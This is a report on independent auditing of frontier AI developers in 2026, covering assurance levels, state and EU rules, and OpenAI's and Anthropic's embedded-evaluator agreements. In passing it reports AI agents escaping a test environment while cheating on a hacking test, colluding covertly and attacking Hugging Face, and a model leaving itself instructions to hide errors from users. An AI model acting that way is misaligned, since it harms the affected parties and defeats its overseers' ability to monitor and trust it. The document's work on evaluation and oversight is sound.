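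Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state in every report how much confidence readers should have in it. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, the auditor accepts less without checking and examines more of the company. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out any serious deception by the company.

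AAL-1 matches current best practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

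As with the Evaluation Assurance Levels in computer security, customers could mistake an AAL for a measure of safety. A company could advertise that it was audited at AAL-2 even if the audit concluded that its safeguards were poor. Under the AAL proposal, reports should give the scope, level and conclusions together, apparently to prevent this confusion.

An important difference is that a higher AAL also requires a broader audit, so a company could not reach a high level by having one modest claim checked very carefully. But there is still no common minimum for what each audit must cover. Under the AAL framework, an individual audit can concentrate on particular areas, such as a company's models or its governance, and only the field as a whole is expected to cover everything. Two companies could therefore receive audits at the same level that looked at rather different things.

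They also propose that findings expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. For example, an audit might assume that a company monitors everything its model does during internal use. If the company switched off part of the monitoring, the finding would lapse without anyone having to prove harm. Customers could then know when a finding is out of date, but somebody would have to report the change.

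### Laws and official commitments

All six documents are voluntary. Lawmakers have started to add legal duties, but they have decided more about who may evaluate a model than about what the evaluator must test.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | Sets standards for independent verification organisations |
| California, AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Creates a registry of evaluators |
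| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Law, with a code that gives the details | Makes developers assess and reduce large-scale risks, with outside evaluators in some cases |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed by six companies | Commits them to work with an outside auditor or evaluator |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Would put testing requirements into federal law |

California's independent verification organisations would employ the people who evaluate AI systems. Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote the law on them, said at an event in New York that companies should know "they're going to be evaluated by folks that understand the process". A register and a set of standards can help ensure that evaluators have this understanding. They resemble the accreditation of security laboratories, from which a buyer can learn that a laboratory is competent but not whether the vendor's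 claims are worth testing.

Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to report in November 2026 on two of the harder questions: whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to admit embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. California thus began to regulate evaluators before deciding what their audits must include. This order makes some sense, because conflicts of interest are a familiar problem, while the science of testing AI changes every few months. But until the state defines an adequate audit, a registered evaluator could presumably perform a narrow one.

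According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November after the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that this was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can punish a company even when there is no agreed testing standard, but only after something has gone wrong, and other developers then have to guess from the outcome what testing a court would consider adequate.

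The European Union's legal duties are the most developed in the table. They apply to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a company that provides such a model must assess and reduce those risks. Koivula and Tlaie note that the Code of Practice specifies when the company needs an independent assessment. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, checks whether companies comply.

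The Code also requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, in an appendix that the International Network cites. This means the result must reflect the ability being tested rather than a flaw in the method, it must hold outside the test, and someone else must be able to repeat it. A developer would struggle to defend a test under these rules if half its tasks were faulty. But two developers could run different tests that both meet these requirements, and their results would still not be comparable.

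The AI Office is working out how to judge outside evaluators. In July 2026 it presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations. The system would score evaluators on their qualifications and on their freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Participants liked the proposal overall but wanted clearer criteria for financial and managerial independence, where Bak-Coleman also found gaps in AEF-1.

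A regulator's score could have more effect than a checklist that evaluators fill in themselves. If the AI Office gave an evaluator a low score for independence, it could presumably give that evaluator's report less weight when judging whether a developer had complied with the law. Developers would then have a reason to choose evaluators the Office trusts. The Office stresses that its views may change as the field develops.

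The United States has relied on promises from AI developers. Under the White House Accord of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia said they would monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions. They also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, as NPR reported. OpenAI now presents its embedded assessments as support for this commitment. It chose the assessors and had a large say in what they would study. Another signatory could keep the same promise with a different kind of evaluator and a much smaller assessment.

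The FRONTIER Act would replace some of this discretion with law. It has supporters in both parties, including the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte. In September, the Democrat Ted Lieu called for a committee vote on it. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thinks an international system for evaluating commercial AI will be very hard to build until the United States has a domestic one.

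Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Finland's foreign ministry. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, suggested to Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries could combine their economic influence with California's to persuade the largest AI companies to follow common guidelines. The Common Criteria shows that a group of countries can get vendors to accept one evaluation standard, but mutual recognition may also let vendors choose a lenient evaluator.

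### Testing for show and minimal compliance

Bauer-Kahan favors strong legal requirements because she worries that companies will otherwise test their models to reassure the public without seriously trying to find problems. Under a voluntary system, a developer that tests thoroughly and publishes a bad result may lose customers to a competitor that tested less. If the law requires both to test, the careful developer no longer has this disadvantage.

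O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues see a different danger in legal duties. They concluded that organisations that assess a system merely to satisfy the law tend to do the least it allows. Such assessments can also make it harder for assessors to win the cooperation they need to change how a company works. For example, an engineer who sees the assessor as a compliance inspector may answer only the questions on the list, and not mention a worrying result that they might have told a colleague about.

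A 2021 New York City law is an example of the danger of a legal duty that covers too little. It requires audits of software that employers use to help choose whom to hire. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites evidence that the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

A narrow legal duty that sets a low minimum can still do some good if some organisations would otherwise fall below it. For example, the British civil service's compulsory certificate kept out many weak candidates after 1855, although most recruits faced easy examinations.

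O'Shaughnessy's warning is therefore a stronger argument against a narrow duty to test than against any duty at all, because developers that do only what the law requires will test more if the law requires more. But a broad requirement that stays useful is hard to write. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues think a proper evaluation needs experts in subjects from cybersecurity and privacy to mental health, and should examine a company's incentives as well as its models. A legislature could list these subjects, but it could hardly specify the tasks and harnesses, and any it did specify might be obsolete before the law took effect.

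Publishing evaluations could make minimal compliance easier to spot. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants evaluators to share their work so that other evaluators can judge its quality. An evaluator who expects rivals to read the report has a reason to do more than the minimum, even if the client has none. Siegel-Singh also compares AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. A law that requires audits but lets developers choose and pay their auditors could create the same kind of market, with more customers because audits would be mandatory. She wants companies and governments to pool the money for audits instead, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

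## Outside assessors inside AI companies, September to December 2026

Three outside researchers spent six days inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026, investigating why its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. In July the agents had escaped from a test environment, apparently while trying to cheat on a hacking test, and broken into the company. The agents found an unauthorised way to communicate with one another, and hundreds eventually joined the attack, which lasted several days, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

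METR had called for this kind of investigation soon after OpenAI admitted the attack. It wanted companies to log every incident in which an agent acted against its developer's intentions, and independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would first establish which models took part, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the models' training. To do this, they would need to run the models themselves and study the training data.

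OpenAI admitted two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. It gave them two days on site at first and later invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. They wrote that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said afterwards the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

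According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no compensation for such work, although OpenAI and other developers give it access to models and free use of them. OpenAI therefore had no fee to withhold over a critical finding. But it decided how long the researchers could stay, and with more time they could have read more of the record themselves.

### The September pledges

In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside auditors permanent access to AI companies. He named METR as a suitable organisation, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's plan and give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

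That would be a large change from the usual practice, in which an outside evaluator receives a model shortly before its release, tests it and reports the result. An employee can also look up how colleagues trained the model, read their discussions of a problem and investigate a suspicion without first negotiating a new agreement.

METR was an obvious candidate, but not a complete outsider. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and its staff include former Anthropic employees. It says it takes no money from the companies it evaluates or from their employees, and in August it announced it had raised $71 million in six months, mostly from foundations and other donors. Barnes said METR was still struggling to hire enough researchers. People who understand how a frontier model is trained have often learned it at a frontier company, so a rule against hiring them would make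 the shortage worse.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture, rather than METR, as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, to lead the work. Tom's Guide points out that Accenture and Anthropic had run a joint business group since December 2025, and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter opposes large commercial ties and payment that depends on findings. Anthropic's payment need not depend on the findings, but the joint business group is hard to reconcile with the letter. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had settled the standards for access, reporting and funding, and said it was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

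Some people in the field thought the companies were promising audits before anyone knew how to do them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that developers do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that an outsider could verify or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, but training may simply have taught the model to do well on those tests. Ajeya Cotra was giving her own views, but she works at METR, and her argument could make its services harder to sell.

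### What METR asked for in October

The negotiations that followed were largely about what outside reviewers could publish. In mid-October Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over this because they feared leaks of trade secrets. In Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, one person familiar with past negotiations explained that some of the information a company most wants to protect is also relevant to a model's risks. For example, an unusual training method might be both a commercial advantage and the reason a model learned to deceive.

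METR set out its own terms on 14 October, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, let assessors publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. It also wanted to be able to say whether a company had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

That month METR also published a proposal for an alignment assessment, an investigation of the worst things a developer's AI agents might plausibly do. According to Mother Jones, METR wrote that independent experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This would include the models' training code and the simulated environments in which they practise.

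Access to training code would let an assessor test explanations for bad behaviour as well as collect examples of it. Suppose an agent hides its mistakes, and the assessor suspects that the company's scoring software rewarded it for appearing to finish every task. The assessor could train a copy of the model with a corrected scoring rule and see whether it hides fewer mistakes. An assessor who can only query the finished model can't run that experiment.

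### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It offered each some of the internal resources its own researchers use, depending on the assessment. These could include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training).

| Assessor | Subject | Limits on the subject |
|---|---|---|
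| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Four agreed claims, with specified models and periods |
| METR | Misbehaviour during training that existing tests may have missed | One training run, the largest of its kind at OpenAI |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Selected tests and a handful of models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI has promised "deep access" without defining it |

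#### Apollo Research

Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work secretly against its developer's intentions. OpenAI already had evidence of something similar from training, when GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

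OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, gives the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- training did not give models an incentive for subversion;
- strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it;
- models have not attempted subversion during internal use;
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

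Cotra said developers rarely make specific claims like these. Apollo could refute the claim about internal use with one clear counterexample but could never fully confirm it. The claim about detection matters for the other three, because if a model can hide its reasoning, Apollo may miss real problems.

OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest people. OpenAI provides the tools and computing power for Apollo's tests.

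Apollo will publish two reports, which will include a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal because a conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo may say how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. For example, if Apollo found that training had rewarded deception, it could publish that finding and say that the best evidence for it had been redacted. If OpenAI disputed the finding, readers would have to decide whom to trust without seeing that evidence.

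The rule about conversations is stricter. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless it can verify it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the system's records. If there were no records and OpenAI declined to confirm the gap, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and that this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some control over facts that only its employees know.

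#### METR

METR has the most freedom of the four to choose its own questions, though only within one training run. OpenAI chose that run, its largest to date using reinforcement learning. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities and change its searches and experiments as it learns more.

This freedom matters because serious misbehaviour may be rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that one in every 10,000 recorded attempts at a task contains a serious violation. If METR read 1,000 records at random, it would have about a 90% chance of finding none (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90). It would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. An assessor who can follow up suspicious patterns should need to read far fewer.

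OpenAI's largest run is a sensible place to look for new problems, so the company did not pick an obviously easy case. But METR needs OpenAI's agreement to compare it with another run, and the two must also agree on METR's access, resources and safety arrangements. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be "less expansive" than METR's October proposal. The two have also preliminarily agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models.

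#### Transluce

Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing how OpenAI tests its models for unwanted behaviour. Transluce staff can examine selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents and a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning and run some of their own tests.

OpenAI already acknowledges some weaknesses in these tests. *How we measure alignment* describes OpenAI's tests of whether an agent gets around restrictions, misleads users about obstacles, takes destructive actions or carries out unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI often writes such a test after discovering a failure, so a new type of failure may not have a test yet. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings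 more often in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect the opposite from a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though the rates differed between tests and real use.

Because Transluce is reviewing the tests rather than only repeating them, it can ask whether they cover the right behaviour. It can also ask for more access during the six weeks. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to grant access, even though Transluce can't overrule a refusal.

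Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and temporary office space. OpenAI also has to approve each team member, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These are legitimate reasons to reject someone, but OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a well-qualified critic.

The biggest restriction is on what Transluce can tell the public. OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal ones. If Transluce's most worrying result came from such a model, the report could not include it.

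The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, however, will receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. A troubling result will therefore reach people beyond the staff who ran the tests, but whether it leads to any change depends on the committee.

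Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

#### Goodfire

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will use their own software to monitor training runs, find faults and help improve the models' behaviour. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them.

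The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought this looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire had refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that recently discussed a sale to OpenAI is an odd choice to judge it. Goodfire also has a tie to OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which invested in it earlier. If Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI build safer models, these ties matter less, but then its work should not count as independent assessment.

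### The dispute over "employee-like access"

The day after the announcement, Mother Jones said the arrangements fell far short of public transparency and objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor. Mother Jones disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Different terms can make sense, since someone studying a model's internals needs different data from someone reviewing tests. But they also make it hard to tell whether one assessor found fewer problems because there were fewer, or because it had less time and access.

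Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed really able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This might well deter an employee who wants to report a problem privately. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots", because they can tell an assessor what to look for.

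None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Von Arx. A company may have good reasons to withhold them, as they could contain customers' information, personal matters and plans for unrelated products. But an assessor might also learn from them that engineers doubted a test that the official documents describe as reliable.

Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee, was the technical contact for the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to the Russian news site Pravda.ru, he wrote that the terms contradicted Altman's pledge and treated auditors like contractors hired for particular tasks. His objection is more persuasive than a general complaint about secrecy because he knew from experience what outside investigators ask for.

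OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for assessing important safety claims.

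The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo thinks truly independent scrutiny requires employee-level access, according to El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad*, and calls its pilot an ambitious first step. The lack of a standard explains why OpenAI had to work out its own terms, but not why those terms were narrower than its chief executive had promised two months earlier.

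Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He feared that the company was quietly replacing the pledge with the weaker Accord, but he was glad that it had voluntarily chosen credible assessors and given them important questions. Both points seem fair. The agreements go well beyond a few days of testing before a release, and Apollo and Transluce in particular can tell readers a good deal about what they were not allowed to see.

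### What Anthropic has arranged

OpenAI also had a working example to follow. On 15 October, Anthropic had announced an agreement with METR that works in nearly the opposite way to OpenAI's approved list for Apollo. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

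METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without permission. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, including customers' data, legally privileged information and details of a model's architecture. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

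| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio is in the first, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio's policy bars developers from removing unfavourable findings, but in this tier Anthropic can refuse to let it publish at all. If they disagreed about publication, SecureBio would presumably have to stay silent or break its agreement. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review.

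Anthropic is also working with Faculty on evaluations and adversarial testing, and was in talks with Hugging Face in October. Anthropic requires evaluators to be competent and independent, for example by not owning its shares or receiving its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR meets the funding condition, but Faculty's parent company, Accenture, would not if Anthropic applied it strictly, because Anthropic planned to pay for the work.

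Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thought the comparison worked against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get teams of examiners with decades of established practice, whereas METR's six have to read a huge number of internal documents while designing their own tests. The three researchers at OpenAI had the same difficulty in August, and more access doesn't help much without time to use it. Bank regulators can also order a bank to change, but METR has no such authority over Anthropic.

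### METR's November reports on Anthropic

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. In November 2026 it published two reports based on extensive non-public data, which suggest that it can publicly disagree with a developer on an important question. Anthropic had said in August that its models had not reached its threshold for AI research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

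METR published a longer assessment of the same subject alongside the review. METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). It also estimated that AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Cotra as saying that, from her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

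METR's range extends both above and below the threshold of two years of progress in one. The result also depends on how much of the acceleration is attributed to AI. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for three-quarters of the increase, simple addition implies that AI alone has raised the speed to about 1.75 times the old rate, which is below the threshold. Anthropic and METR could therefore agree on the data and still disagree about whether the models had crossed the threshold.

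Anthropic's redactions keep readers from settling the question themselves. Among other things, Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. That analysis would have helped readers judge how soon the risk might grow.

The redaction terms for this work were broader than those Anthropic had announced in October. METR's review states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just customers' data, legal advice and a few technical details. The most likely explanation is that the project began under an older agreement, since METR's staff had worked on it for several months. METR was able to disclose the redactions and describe those important to its conclusions. Future reports should show whether Anthropic redacts less under the narrower terms.

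## Which powers let an outside body enforce a standard

METR could publicly disagree with Anthropic, but it could not make the company change its threshold, test another risk or delay a release. Many people who work on AI evaluation want outside bodies to have more power. They disagree about which power matters most and about whether an outside body can enforce any standard while developers choose what is tested.

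### Three views on who should choose the content

Some think outsiders must choose what is tested, because a company that writes its own test can leave out whatever would embarrass it. Brundage and colleagues lean this way when they ask auditors to define their own metrics. Thurnherr and colleagues do so for the gravest risks, and they want publicly accountable government bodies to do more of the test writing where companies and third-party evaluators both have competing incentives. They cite a comparison of nine auditing regimes, in which public bodies and their appointees tended to do more of the testing and judging when the risks were high and the information was sensitive. The comparison also warned that too much public involvement might make a regime less efficient.

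Others would let developers choose most of what is tested if an outside body enforced a common minimum, the test conditions, and disclosure of what each developer tested and left out. The EU's Code of Practice is fairly close to this. One clear reason to enforce test conditions is that developers report scores on the same test in different ways. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported results on 477 of the 500 tasks. Anthropic used 489 tasks for one model and all 500 for later ones. It also averaged scores over five attempts for some models and 25 for another.

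The Frontier Model Forum and others who want developers to lead argue that developers know their systems best and that a fixed test soon goes out of date. Thurnherr and colleagues partly agree. Some methods of drawing out a model's abilities take many rounds of trial and error on that particular model, so whoever writes the test needs nearly as much access as whoever runs it. They also think that when a danger is close and no adequate test exists, whoever can write one fastest should do so.

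People who mainly fear that developers will hide a weakness will probably prefer outside control, while people who mainly fear obsolete tests will prefer to let developers lead. Other industries have tried versions of all three arrangements.

### When firms can design their own rules

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, ask when a government should let firms write their own safety rules. A regulator can require a particular technology, such as a chimney filter, or a result, such as smoke below a set limit. Under what they call management-based regulation, the regulator instead requires each firm to study its own hazards and write a plan to control them.

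American meat plants have worked this way under rules that the Department of Agriculture issued in 1996. Inspectors had relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, which is a poor way to find bacteria. Under the new rules, each plant lists the hazards at every stage of production, identifies the points where it can control them, sets a limit for each one, and records whether it stayed within that limit. The plant doesn't need approval for its plan, but inspectors can read the plan and the records, take their own samples, and cite the plant if its plan is inadequate or it ships contaminated meat.

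Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach is strongest when firms differ from one another or change their methods quickly, so that no single technology suits them all, and when the government cannot easily measure the harm directly. Both conditions hold for AI developers, because their models change every few months and nobody can directly measure how much a model adds to the risk of a biological attack.

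The regulator must also understand the goal well enough to recognise a bad plan, which is harder with AI. A meat inspector who doubts a plan can send a sample to a laboratory, but officials have no comparably reliable way to test a developer's plan for detecting deception.

Coglianese and Lazer also model the firm's incentives. Let *C* be the cost of studying a hazard and *M* the firm's net gain from acting on what it finds, which may be negative. Before the study, the firm knows only the expected value, E(*M*). Without regulation, it will study the hazard if E(*M*) − *C* > 0, and act on the findings if *M* > 0. A regulator can change both decisions with one penalty for not studying the hazard and another for not acting on the findings.

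Penalizing developers only for failing to fix the flaws they find can backfire. Suppose a study costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that would cost $100 million to fix. If the law makes the developer fix any flaw it finds, the study has an expected cost of $12 million ($2 million for the work plus 10% of $100 million for the repair). Leaving aside any harm the flaw might do to the developer itself, the developer saves money by skipping the study unless the expected penalty for skipping it is above $12 million. A developer that does run the study has a reason to hide any flaw it finds.

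Requiring firms only to make a plan can still have some effect. Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but doesn't make them carry out the plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. These were the firms' own reports, and many of the projects presumably saved money. A developer might likewise fix a flaw that is cheap to fix after a required study, but it would be much less willing to delay a valuable release.

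In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash thought the results of management-based methods were unlikely to be large or reliable enough for the methods to become the mainstay of environmental protection. This is a significant concession, since Coglianese had co-written the case for the approach.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to keep outside auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, many factories with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured their pollution and reported to the state regulator. The state's High Court had tried to keep the auditors independent. Auditors needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, which they could lose for false reports, and a firm could not audit the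 same factory for more than three years in a row.

These safeguards didn't work. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and factories all considered the audits unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study. At the average price paid, many auditors were probably not taking all the required samples.

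The researchers and the regulator then tried a different system. Of 473 factories in the study, they randomly chose 233 to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits.
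- In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely put a reading within the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to do this. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

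The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network behind the project, puts the drop at 28% in its summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depended on one another. For example, a well-paid auditor might still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and a randomly assigned auditor might still skip the sampling if the fee didn't cover it.

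Auditors in this experiment used standard methods to measure a list of pollutants that the regulator had already set, including sulphur dioxide and suspended particles. A factory could persuade its auditor to write down a false number but could not replace one pollutant with another that it controlled better. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about how to get honest readings when outsiders have chosen what is measured, but it provides little evidence about who should make that choice. An honest evaluator assigned at random to an AI developer would report truthfully on whatever claims the developer had decided to make.

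Even when the audit's content was fixed, factories could avoid a bad reading. They knew the audit dates in advance, so they could switch on their pollution controls for the day. Around 30% of factories in each group submitted no report in a typical year. The law allowed the regulator to close them for this, but much of the non-reporting went unpunished, according to the researchers' separate project report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013).

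In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors for factories covered by its audit scheme. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the factory nor an official can influence the choice, and the factory pays a fixed fee.

Evaluators would be harder to assign at random in AI than auditors were in Gujarat, which had dozens of audit firms. Only a few organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and some of their staff have worked for the developers. Developers would also have to share secrets with evaluators they had not chosen. An outside body could vet evaluators in advance, but that would shrink the pool further.

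Repeat checks would also have to be more frequent. If an auditor falsifies ten visits and each has a 20% chance of a repeat check, the chance that all ten escape is 0.8^10, or about 11%. At the same rate, an AI evaluator who does only two assessments a year and falsifies both would have a 64% chance of escaping. Repeating half of the assessments would reduce that to 25%, but would add a lot of work in a field already short of people.

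### Ratings paid for by bond issuers

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies, unlike Gujarat's auditors, had power over content. They wrote their own criteria and decided what evidence justified a top rating. But bond issuers paid for the ratings and could choose which agency to hire, so an agency with strict criteria risked losing business.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how this affected ratings. Griffin and Tang compared how two teams at one agency assessed collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of loans or bonds. The team that monitored these securities judged them more accurately than the team that handled the business of rating them, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades. The agency apparently had better information than its published ratings reflected. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same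 companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

In a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general, the credit rating agencies committed to charging issuers upfront. This made it more expensive for issuers to collect several ratings and buy only the most favorable, but they still chose and paid the agencies. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform enacted in any industry that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

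Control over what is tested is not enough to protect a standard if the organisation being tested can choose its examiner. Even if evaluators wrote every test themselves, an AI developer could still invite a different evaluator next time.

### A common fund for AI evaluators

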